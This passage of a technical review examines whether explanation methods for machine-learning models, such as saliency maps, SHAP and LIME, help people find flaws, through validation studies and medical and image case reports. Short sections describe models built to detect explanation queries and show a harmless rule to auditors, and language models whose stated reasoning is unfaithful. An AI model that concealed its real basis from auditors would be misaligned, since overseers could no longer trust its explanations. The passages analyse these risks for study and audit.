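Researchers in explainable AI seldom test their explanations on people. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a large database of research literature and found 18,254 papers on the subject. Of these, 253 mentioned evaluation with people in their title or abstract, and 128 of those, or 0.7 per cent of the total, had run a human study.

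The true share is probably higher, because the search missed any user study whose abstract didn't use the expected words. An earlier survey cited by Suh and colleagues covered 300 papers from leading AI conferences and found that one in five had tested with users. But even if the search missed nine studies out of ten, the share would be only about 7 per cent. Some of the 128 studies were also weak. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and many only asked participants whether they found the output explainable.

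Most of the field's evidence is therefore mathematical or computational. It is better at ruling explanations out than at showing that they work. People can find a flaw through an explanation only if the explanation contains some trace of it. If a proof or an experiment shows that it contains none, even experts can't use the explanation to find the flaw. But computation alone can't establish whether anyone would notice an existing trace.

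### Random networks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised a simple test. Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so a map that stays the same when the weights are random cannot describe what the network learned. The test has four steps:

1. Compute the saliency map of a trained network for a picture, such as a photograph of a bird.
2. Replace the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and compute the map again.
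3. Continue layer by layer towards the input until the whole network is random.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original, for instance by comparing how the two maps rank the pixels.

Another version of the test randomises the data. The researchers shuffle the labels of the training pictures and train a new network on them. The network can reach 95 per cent accuracy on these pictures only by memorising them, and it does no better than chance on new ones. If its maps look like those of a network trained on the correct labels, the maps do not reflect any real relation between pictures and labels.

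Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed when the network's layers were randomized. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values as it works backwards through the network, failed. Its map of the bird barely changed even when every layer was random. Integrated gradients had a mixed result. The plus and minus signs of its scores became random almost at once, but a map that ignored the signs still showed the shape of the bird.

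Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in a picture without using any model. Its output looked very similar to the maps that failed. A developer who sees the bird's outline highlighted may conclude that the network relies on the bird, but the same outline would appear for a network that had learned nothing.

Defenders of these methods have replied that the test is a poor way to rank them. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) shows that pure noise scores extremely well, because two noisy maps never resemble each other. The paper also points out that the lower layers stay intact for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no later layer can, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after the upper layers are randomized. Binder,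 Weber and colleagues also ran a different test, in which they blurred parts of each picture and checked whether the model's output changed most when the blurred parts were those with the highest scores on the map. Guided Backpropagation did better on this test than plain gradients and integrated gradients.

Test results also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures that contained more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object and passed the test.

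These replies show that a good score means little, but they give weaker reasons to dismiss a bad one. Intact lower layers cannot explain why a map stays similar when every layer of the network is random, and Binder and colleagues accept that a good map should depend on the weights. A failure is best treated as a warning to test the method on a task where the right answer is known.

The same problem affects methods for examining the inside of language models. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and ran a standard analysis, which found brain regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. The analysis had made so many comparisons that some showed a response by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with BERT, a language model, using random weights. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film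 reviews and looked for activations that correlated with whether the review was positive. They found some, although the model had learned nothing. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

A standard correction for multiple comparisons removes the correlations, but the problem with the probe is harder to fix. Even a random network passes on some information about the words it receives, so a probe can find sentiment in the activations even though the network doesn't use it. The paper also cites findings that random networks contain seemingly meaningful internal features like those described in the previous section.

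As a remedy, the paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical finding. Researchers would run the same method on several random copies of the network and claim only what stands out from those results. With B copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 copies are enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05. This deals with false alarms, but not with what the paper describes as a deeper problem, that several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well. In that case, the paper recommends reporting all of them.

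### Impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some popular attribution scores can be no better than guessing. The proof covers every method with two properties:

- The method is complete. Its scores add up in the way already described for SHAP: Σ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)], where the average is over a set of comparison cases.
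- The method is linear. If the model merely adds up a separate curve for each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own curve.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The trouble is easiest to see in a model with a single feature, where completeness alone fixes the score. Suppose that a bank predicts default from debt alone, and that half of its past borrowers owed £20,000 and half £80,000. An applicant owes £50,000, and four different models all put the risk at 0.40:

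| How risk changes with debt | Risk at £20,000 | Risk at £50,000 | Risk at £80,000 | Average for past borrowers | SHAP score for debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays flat | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Rises | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Falls | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Rises until £60,000, then falls | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Debt gets a score of zero in three of the models, but paying off some of it would leave the applicant's risk unchanged in one, lower it in another and raise it in the third. The fourth model can be identical to the one in which risk rises with debt for all debts near £50,000, and debt can still get a different score, because the score also depends on the model's predictions for borrowers very unlike the applicant. Similarly, a score of zero for postcode would not prove that a model ignored it.

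The general theorem needs two assumptions. The feature must be able to vary around the applicant's value, with some comparison cases outside that range. The family of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the applicant with simple straight-line pieces elsewhere, which neural networks can do. Now suppose that someone uses only the scores to decide between two possible behaviours, such as "risk rises with debt" and "risk falls with debt". The theorem states that

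specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the worst-case probability of recognising the second behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the corresponding probability for the first. A coin flip achieves 0.5 for both, and no rule based on the scores can raise one above 0.5 without lowering the other below it.

This result covers the worst case, and real training might never produce such models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether the scores could show if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image experiments are less relevant to flaws like the hospital's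 tag, because they changed one pixel at a time by at most a tenth of its range, whereas a tag covers many pixels and is either present or absent.

Their alternative is to query the model directly instead of using attribution scores. To find out whether a model reacts to a ten-pixel watermark, a developer can vary those pixels at random and watch the output. If the output can't change faster than a known rate, about 20,000 queries are enough to catch more than 90 per cent of sensitive models without any false alarms. But the developer has to suspect the watermark first, and attribution methods are supposed to help find such features.

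Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could behave on other cases. If a developer knows that the model's output changes smoothly, the slope of the output for one applicant limits what the output can be for similar applicants, but it sets no such limit if the output may jump anywhere. Similarly, SHAP is informative for shallow decision trees but not for trees of unlimited depth.

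The result gives some support to Rudin, since post hoc explanations are most reliable for models that are fairly simple. It also suggests that developers can still use them with complex models. Günther and colleagues see less of a problem in debugging than in legal or safety-critical settings. A developer can follow up a suspicious score by querying the model, but a refused applicant usually has only the explanation.

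### When methods disagree

Different explanation methods often give different reasons for the same output. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used such methods, and 21 of them had often run into these disagreements. One recalled a refused loan where a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal according to one explanation and against the refusal according to another.

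The data scientists cared less about the exact scores than about which features came top, in what order and with which sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement is the share of the top k that appear in the same position in both. If one method ranks debt, income and age highest, in that order, and another ranks debt, postcode and income, feature agreement is two-thirds and rank agreement is one-third.

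They then compared six methods on four datasets. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, rank agreement among the top 11 words was mostly below 0.1. On photographs, LIME and SHAP ranked segments similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture, had a correlation of 0.001 when ranking single pixels. When the researchers showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations, 86 per cent of the responses either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or amounted to not knowing.

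Defenders reply that the methods measure different things, so we should not expect them to agree. In the loan example, LIME alone could give two correct scores for the same feature. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes the related point that SHAP scores depend on the choice of how to handle missing features. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreements to this choice and to how methods divide up the joint effect of several features. It also looks for groups of cases in which the explanations agree. *XALIGN* (2026) treats disagreement as a source of insight into the model.

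This defence is mathematically sound, but it requires users to understand what each score measures. A credit analyst who doesn't know this can't tell whether the postcode is missing from a list because the model ignores it or because the method measures something else. When looking for flaws, it makes sense to follow up any suspicious feature, even if it appears in only one of the lists.

Explanations can also differ because the models do. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared models across 24 datasets and found that models with identical predictions could have quite different attributions, especially when one was built from decision trees and the other was linear. Two models can reach the same outputs in different ways, so this difference need not be a fault in the explanations. A bank can therefore learn little about a replacement model from an audit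 of the old one, even if both make the same decisions.

According to *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If two such features matter equally, then for every model that relies more on one, an equally accurate model relies more on the other. In the paper's simulations, the order of the two features flipped about half the time. If income and house value were such a pair, retraining the loan model on similar data could swap their places in the explanation without changing how well the model predicts.

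### Models built to look innocent

A bank that wants to reassure a regulator could choose the method whose list leaves out the postcode, or it could tamper with the model. The students in Lakkaraju and Bastani's experiment saw explanations that the researchers had written to mislead, but a dishonest supplier can get a similar result from a standard method by altering the model being explained.

Some of the invented cases that LIME and SHAP rely on look nothing like real people, so a supplier could add a component that recognises them. The model would use the postcode for real applicants and switch to a harmless rule, based on debt, whenever a query looked invented. The explanation method would then mostly describe the harmless rule. Günther and colleagues cite several demonstrations that dishonest providers can fool local explanation methods, and work in which developers build a model so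 that its explanations always look harmless. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a way to alter a picture so that one can change the saliency map at will while the model's output stays the same.

Such attacks need someone with a motive and control over the model or its inputs, so they give developers no reason to distrust explanations of their own models. They matter when the organisation under examination also supplies the explanation. Günther and colleagues note that checking those explanations afterwards is also hard. An auditor may learn more from the bank's actual decisions, for instance by comparing those for applicants with similar finances from different postcodes.

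### The stated reasoning of language models

Language models can give misleading reasons even when no one has tampered with them. Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasoning reflects what led to its answer by changing either the question or the reasoning. They might add a note to the question that suggests a particular answer, and see whether the model switches to that answer without mentioning the note. Or they might cut the reasoning short or insert a mistake, and see whether the final answer changes. If it never does, the model probably didn't need the reasoning to reach the answer.

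*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites studies from 2023 and 2024 as evidence that the explanations models give for their own answers are often unfaithful. An answer can have many plausible explanations, and the model may give any of them. The studies tested models that are now several generations old, so they don't show how often current models give unfaithful explanations.

Some models carry out intermediate steps as internal numbers instead of text. Researchers had proposed interpretations of these "latent thoughts", but studies from 2026 found that the thoughts often did not cause the models' answers.

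### Scores for expert-like reasoning

Another test compares an explanation with how a specialist would reason. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2026) calls a match between them "expert alignment" and introduces a benchmark for it, with seven tasks from medicine, psychology and cosmology. In one task, a language model predicts from a patient's records whether the patient will develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and explains its prediction.

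For each task, the researchers drew up a list of criteria with specialists in the field. One criterion for sepsis is that age over 65 increases the risk. Another language model then scores each explanation. It splits the text into single claims, discards those that are irrelevant or unsupported by the records, and groups the rest by criterion. A claim gets 1 if its group fully matches a criterion, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 otherwise. Discarded claims also get 0. The score of an explanation with n claims is the average:

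score = (1/n) Σ cᵢ

"The patient is at risk because they are 72" would count as a full match. When simply asked for an explanation, GPT-5.2 Pro averaged 0.91 on recognising emotions in online comments, but about 0.43 on sepsis.

The formula would give an explanation a higher score for leaving out a bad reason. Suppose an explanation makes four claims that fully match the criteria, and a fifth claim that the model gave weight to which ward the patient came from. If the fifth claim matches no criterion, the score is 4/5, or 0.8. Omitting that claim raises the score to 1.0, although the prediction still depends on the ward.

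Havaldar and colleagues present expert alignment as separate from faithfulness, so the score works as designed. But they also suggest that future work could train models to produce explanations with high alignment. Without a check on faithfulness, such training could teach models to give reasons that experts accept, regardless of what the models based their predictions on.

The same gap affects one of their conclusions. They found that alignment was mostly unrelated to accuracy, and inferred that today's best models do not appear to rely on expert reasoning. But the benchmark scores only what the models wrote. A model might use the patient's age and fail to mention it, or mention it without using it. A low score can help reveal a flaw only if there is separate evidence that the explanation is faithful.

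### Simulated users

Some researchers replace the human user with a program. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes SimEvals, models trained to do the user's job in one setting. In fraud detection, a SimEval receives what an analyst would see, namely the transaction, the fraud model's score and an explanation. It learns from past cases to predict whether the transaction was fraudulent. If it does no better than a SimEval trained without the explanation, the explanation probably adds no useful information for that task. The results matched those of a study with real fraud analysts, whose decisions did not improve with any of three explanation methods.

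A SimEval measures whether an explanation contains the information a user needs, but it doesn't test whether a person would find it. Chen and Talwalkar recommend using it to choose which explanations to include in a user study. A SimEval could also reject a useful explanation, because the model that stands in for the user learns only from its training cases. A radiologist would dismiss a hospital's tag on an X-ray as irrelevant to pneumonia, but a stand-in trained on X-rays in which the tag predicts the disease would learn to rely on it.

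General-purpose models have more background knowledge. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) tested 14 models that can read text and images on tasks adapted from five earlier human studies. They checked whether the models ranked different kinds of explanation in the same order as people had. The average correlation was 0.65, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

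In the study closest to finding flaws, 70 healthcare professionals had tried to improve a model by editing its training data, each with the help of one of three explanation dashboards. The average correlation was 0.57, with a wide margin of uncertainty (0.21 to 0.64), and two of the more advanced language models, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Claude 4.8 Opus, scored −0.5. Three of the five studies, including this one, compared only three conditions. With so few, a random order has a positive correlation half the time, so the score of any single model means little. The positive correlations for 12 of the 14 models in the data-editing study are better evidence, though models with similar training may make similar mistakes.

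Kenny and colleagues say their method should complement user testing, not replace it. They found it most reliable for comparing very different kinds of explanation, where people's results also differ most. No participants in the five studies were asked whether a model had a flaw, so it is still unknown whether simulated users overlook the same flaws as people do.

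## Case reports of flaws found through explanations

The flaws in the following cases arose by accident during training, so the people who found them did not know beforehand what they would find.

### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a US research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. The project measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. On one dataset a neural network reached 0.86, while logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, reached 0.77.

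The project also trained a less accurate system of readable rules. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one of these rules was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Asthma actually makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Caruana's slides *Transparent ML* (2017) add that people with asthma often seek care sooner. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home might have withheld the treatment that had kept such patients alive.

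The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. It could have removed the asthma feature or retrained the networks without these patients, but it rejected the networks because nobody could tell what else they had learned. Pregnant patients, for instance, might also have received more intensive care and therefore appeared to be at lower risk than they were. The team chose logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but a developer could correct the weight by hand.

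Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model with pairwise terms on data from the same project, covering 14,199 patients. Its AUC was 0.857 on test patients, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. The graph for asthma again showed a lower risk, and a developer could delete or redraw it. The researchers also noticed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to lower the risk, patterns the original project had missed. They suspected the same cause but had not yet confirmed it.

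Ordinary testing would probably not have exposed the asthma rule. The asthma patients in the test data had received the same intensive care, so the rule made the model's predictions for them more accurate. A test at another hospital would have had the same problem if physicians there treated asthma patients as urgently. A table of death rates for patients with and without asthma would probably have shown the pattern, but only if someone had thought to make one.

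Asthma affects the course of pneumonia, so it is not a spurious cue. The flaw came from using predictions about treated patients to decide whom to treat. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) describes the same model as good for a health insurer, which only needs to know what usually happens to such patients.

The pneumonia model had 56 graphs, few enough for a person to read them all. A second model in the 2015 paper, used to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, had more than 4,000 terms. Caruana and colleagues examined its predictions for three patients instead of reading the whole model, so they could easily have missed a rule like the one about asthma.

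### Clever Hans and the horse tag

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, answering by scraping a hoof. According to heise online's *Smart Hans effect*, he could tell from his trainer when to stop. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) identifies the cue as subtle facial expressions, and Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner's face. Machine-learning researchers now call it a Clever Hans effect when a model gets the right answers by relying on a spurious cue.

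The best-known example comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which compared a neural network with an older type of image classifier based on Fisher vectors. Both had excellent test accuracy on a standard set of 9,963 photographs, including on those of horses.

The researchers explained the outputs with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts from the model's output and divides it among the parts of the previous layer according to how much each contributed, then repeats the step until it reaches the pixels. The pixel scores Rₚ add up to the output:

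Σ Rₚ = f(x)

The neural network's heat map was brightest on the horse and rider, while the older model's was brightest in the lower left corner, where a tag named the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and users of the dataset had overlooked it. To confirm that the older model relied on the tag, Lapuschkin and colleagues cut it out of horse pictures, which weakened that model's prediction considerably but hardly affected the neural network's. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older model changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

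The test pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures, so accuracy on them could not reveal the problem. Pictures from other collections might have shown a drop in accuracy, but not its cause.

Looking at heat maps one by one is slow, so the researchers also developed spectral relevance analysis, which sorts them into groups. It computes a heat map for every picture in a class and measures how similar the maps are to each other. In the standard form of this kind of clustering, the similarities form a matrix W, and the analysis uses

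L = D − W

where D is a diagonal matrix containing the row totals of W. If the maps fell into k completely separate groups, exactly k of the eigenvalues of L (numbers that characterise a matrix) would be zero. Real groups overlap a little, so the analyst looks for a few eigenvalues near zero followed by a clear gap. A person then inspects each group to see what its maps have in common.

The analysis found four groups among the older model's horse pictures. The model relied on the horse and rider in one group, on hurdles and other riding equipment in another, and on the source tag in the remaining two, one of upright pictures and one of wide pictures. The researchers already knew about the tag, but the analysis also exposed a new flaw in the neural network, which had looked like the sounder model. The network accepted only square pictures, so the software padded the edges of the others. In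 aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

Lapuschkin and colleagues had previously looked through heat maps for all 20 classes in the dataset without noticing the padding, even though they are specialists and found another flaw with the same kind of explanation. They suggest using such findings to improve the model or the data.

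### COVID-19 X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several research groups reported models that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many had taken the X-rays of infected patients from one collection and those of uninfected patients from another. Any difference between the collections, such as the style of lettering, therefore predicted the disease. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way to see what they would learn. The researchers combined 408 X-rays of infected patients, mostly from scientific publications and websites, with 112,120 X-rays from a US research hospital.

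The networks were almost perfect on new images from the same collections, but lost about half of their advantage over guessing on images from Spanish hospitals. The researchers also trained networks on the Spanish images and tested them on the original collections. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) reports AUCs of 0.70 and 0.76 for the two external tests, against more than 0.99 for both internal ones. Nine other network designs, some built specifically for COVID-19, showed similar drops.

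The external test therefore revealed a problem before anyone looked at an explanation, and the explanations then helped the researchers work out what it was. Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often also highlighted the markers for the left or right side of the body, arrows, image edges and shoulders. The researchers also trained generative networks to make X-rays from one group look like those from the other. These networks changed the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but also the markers and the borders of the image.

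To confirm that the markers mattered, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between X-rays of an infected and an uninfected patient. The swap multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the uninfected patient and divided them by about 280 for the infected one. Of 1,000 random patches of the same size, at most four had a larger effect. These figures come from a single pair of images, so they show how strongly the markers could affect a prediction but not how often they determined it.

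Inspecting the data, without any model, would also have helped. When the researchers averaged the X-rays in each collection, the average images showed the differences in markers and borders. External tests can miss cues that both sets of hospitals share. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both sets of images, and could use either as a stand-in for the disease if it differed between infected and uninfected patients. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. They recommended training on X-rays that resemble those of the patients on whom hospitals will use the model.

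### Skin photographs and altered images

A model that classifies photographs of skin may respond to the lighting or overall colour of the image, and saliency maps show such effects poorly. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues therefore used counterfactual images to audit five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lookalikes (*Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, 2023). Two were smartphone apps for consumers, and a later version of a third had received approval in Europe. The five classifiers' accuracy varied and was often low, and none did well on the one set of images that was new to all of them.

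For each classifier, the researchers trained a generative network to turn a photograph into two versions, one that the classifier rated as benign and one that it rated as malignant. They designed the training so that the network would change only things that affected the classifier's output. Two dermatologists independently examined thousands of these images without knowing which version was which, judged which one looked more like melanoma, and described the differences in their own words.

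For all five classifiers, the difference noted most often was darker pigment in the mole or lesion, which dermatologists also consider. But features of the surrounding skin also mattered, including hair, brown spots and pinkness. The same feature could affect classifiers in opposite ways. Pinker skin shifted DeepDerm's output towards benign and that of Scanoma, one of the apps, towards malignant.

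The researchers confirmed this by shifting the colours of 20,260 images and running the classifiers again. They couldn't reliably change most of the other features separately, so the findings about those features depend on the generated images and the dermatologists' descriptions. The "malignant" versions also tended to have darker surrounding skin. This could reflect skin tone, lighting or camera settings, which the method can't separate. Any of these could make the classifiers less reliable for people with dark skin.

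In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), the dermatologist Roxana Daneshjou, a co-author of the audit, suggests that a classifier might respond to hair because many melanomas in its training data happened to be on hairy skin. A developer could check this hypothesis in the training data. The audit did not repair any of the classifiers, and the developers of some other classifiers had declined to release their full models to the researchers.

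### Flaws that other models inherit

Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that they adapt to their own task. Foundation models learn mostly without task-specific labels, which is known as unsupervised learning. A flaw in one can spread to every model built on it. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for such flaws in several image models.

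One of them, PubMedCLIP, converts a medical image x into a list of numbers, Φ(x), so that similar images get similar lists. The researchers trained a simple classifier on these numbers to detect COVID-19 in X-rays. It was right 88.6 per cent of the time when infected and uninfected patients counted equally. They then used a method called BiLRP to explain why the model treated two X-rays as similar. The similarity is the dot product

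y = ⟨Φ(x), Φ(x′)⟩

and BiLRP divides y among pairs of patches, one from each image. For X-rays of infected patients, the similarity came from lettering that appeared on both images. BIFOLD's *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, an account from the researchers' institute, traces this reliance on text to CLIP, the general image model from which PubMedCLIP was adapted.

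The classifier raised no false alarms for uninfected patients from one collection, but did so for 40 per cent of those from the other, a figure based on only 25 images. Anyone who compared accuracy by collection could have found the weakness without an explanation, but they would have needed to know where each image came from, which BiLRP did not require.

CLIP had the same flaw with ordinary photographs, treating pictures of garbage trucks as similar partly because of a logo in the corner. When Kauffmann and colleagues added the logo to every picture in a set of truck photographs, the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0 to 80.5 per cent. After they removed the internal features that responded most to text, accuracy on the pictures with logos returned to 85.0 per cent.

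A model for factory inspection had a less visible flaw. It detected defects by comparing a photograph of a product with photographs of flawless ones. The heat maps were brightest on the defects, but part of the score came from the background. When the researchers separated coarse patterns in the image from fine ones, they found that the background score came mostly from very fine detail unrelated to the defects. They therefore tested the effect of a factory switching to better image-resizing software, which smooths out such detail. The model then missed 26 per cent of defects instead of 4 per cent. Blurring the images slightly before they entered the model solved most of the problem.

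In these two examples, researchers found a flaw through an explanation, confirmed it, and made a repair that worked. However, they simulated the change of software, and they were machine-learning specialists using methods that few inspectors would know. Kauffmann and colleagues present their work as the first to show these effects in unsupervised learning, but *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already found them in every anomaly detector it examined. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, 2025) describes similar work on four medical datasets, which identified natural and planted cues and reduced the models' reliance on them.

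All of these studies used images. Kauffmann and colleagues note that researchers have extended the underlying explanation method to transformers, the type of network behind large language models, and suggest using it to examine what those models have learned.

### What developers and domain experts contributed

The cases required different kinds of knowledge:

| Case | Developer's contribution | Domain expert's contribution |
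|---|---|---|
| Asthma | A readable model that people could edit | How asthma affects pneumonia, and how hospitals treated these patients |
| Horse tag | Heat maps, and tests with the tag removed or added | None needed, since anyone can see that a tag is not a horse |
| COVID-19 X-rays | External tests, saliency maps and marker swaps | Which parts of an X-ray show the disease |
| Skin photographs | Altered images and the colour test | Names for the differences, and which of them matter medically |
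| Factory inspection | The analysis of fine detail and the resizing test | None reported |

Domain knowledge mattered most when the suspicious feature could have been a real discovery. A developer might find it odd that a model predicts a lower risk of death for patients with asthma, but a surprising rule can also be a new finding. Knowing that these patients had received intensive care settled the question and showed why deleting the rule was safer than trusting it.

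Without such knowledge, an odd pattern can remain unexplained. In the additive pneumonia model, the predicted risk jumped slightly at age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues thought retirement might explain the first jump, perhaps through changes in activity or health insurance. They could not tell whether the second came from how physicians treat very old patients or was an accident of the model.

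The COVID-19 case shows little about what a medical expert or a computer scientist could do alone. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the two students who led the audit were training in medicine while working on doctorates in computer science. They could recognise a misplaced highlight on an X-ray and also design the experiment to test it. Few hospitals or software companies can expect to have people with both skills examining every model.

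### Missed flaws and other ways to find them

Case reports leave out the people who looked at explanations of flawed models and noticed nothing, but the COVID-19 models provide some evidence of them. DeGrave notes that groups developing such models had each published between one and three saliency maps as part of their evaluation, which he considers too few to uncover errors.

*Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* warns that confirmation bias can lead people to overestimate a model when they interpret heat maps. A pathologist who sees a bright spot over a tumour may conclude that the model recognises cancer, although it could be responding to how the laboratory stained the tissue there. Looking at more heat maps may not be enough to reveal such a flaw.

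Researchers have also found serious flaws without explanations. DeGrave describes models that detected a collapsed lung partly from the chest drain that physicians insert after diagnosing it. Researchers discovered this by comparing accuracy across groups of patients. Others compared the outputs of a skin-cancer system approved in Europe before and after marking the skin with the violet ink that surgeons use, and found that the ink changed the outputs. In a real case similar to the example of the hospital's tag, researchers combined group comparisons with saliency maps to show that a pneumonia model was using markers to identify the hospital.

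Researchers can also test the data before training a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models that each respond to a single irrelevant property of an X-ray, such as sharpness or contrast. If one of these models can distinguish infected from uninfected patients, the dataset contains a spurious cue. In COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, both sharpness and contrast predicted the diagnosis. Three collections assembled by medical professionals did not have this problem.

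None of these case reports compares the methods fairly, for instance by giving one team explanations and another team the same amount of time to run external tests and inspect the data. It is therefore hard to say how many of the flaws only an explanation would have revealed. The asthma rule is a strong candidate, because even tests on new patients might have confirmed it. The COVID-19 models are a weaker one, because their poor external results had already shown that something was wrong. But Lapuschkin and colleagues found a source tag without looking for one, whereas someone testing for drains, ink or sharpness must first suspect that cue.

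## Experiments with flaws planted on purpose

Case reports can't show how often people overlook a flaw, so researchers also build flaws into models themselves, show people the models with an explanation and record who notices. If they mix in some sound models, each answer is a hit (the person catches the flaw), a miss, a false alarm (the person objects to a sound model) or a correct acceptance. Two ratios summarise the results:

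recall = hits / (hits + misses)

precision = hits / (hits + false alarms)

The experiments need sound models as well as flawed ones, because otherwise a tester who suspects every model would seem skilled. Suppose that 10 out of 20 models have a flaw. A tester who calls all 20 flawed has a recall of 100 per cent but a precision of only 50 per cent, the same precision one could expect from tossing a coin.

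Planted flaws may be easier to spot than natural ones, and people in an experiment about faulty models probably look harder than they would at work. A low detection rate is therefore more informative than a high one.

### Huskies and wolves

An early, much-cited experiment of this kind appeared in 2016 together with LIME, the method that fits a simple model around one case. LIME's developers trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on only 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal looked like.

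The researchers showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right. In the other two, the classifier had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw LIME explanations of the same ten predictions and answered the questions again.

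| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the explanations may not have caused all of it. No comparison group answered the questions twice without seeing explanations, so some students might have thought of the snow just from looking again. The two mistakes were already clues to it, and 12 students had noticed it before seeing the explanations. The experiment also had no classifier without a planted flaw, so it could not measure false alarms. Seeing explanations might have made these students suspicious of any model.

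### Four kinds of defect

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted a wider range of defects in image classifiers. They sorted them by whether the defect enters through the training data, the model's weights or the pictures the model receives later. Before involving any users, they checked whether saliency maps and other attribution methods reflected each defect:

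| Where the defect enters | What the researchers did | What the maps showed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Put every bird against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest | The background mattered |
| Training data | Swapped the labels of 10 per cent of the pictures | Mislabelled pictures had much the same maps as they did with correct labels |
| Weights | Replaced trained weights with random ones, layer by layer | Some methods' maps hardly changed, as in the randomisation tests described earlier |
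| Later pictures | Gave networks pictures unlike those in their training data | Some maps looked like those of a suitable network, although they ranked the pixels quite differently |

The researchers also confirmed that the network had learned the first defect. When given pictures of skies and bamboo forests with no animals in them, it still sorted them into "bird" and "dog" with 97 per cent accuracy.

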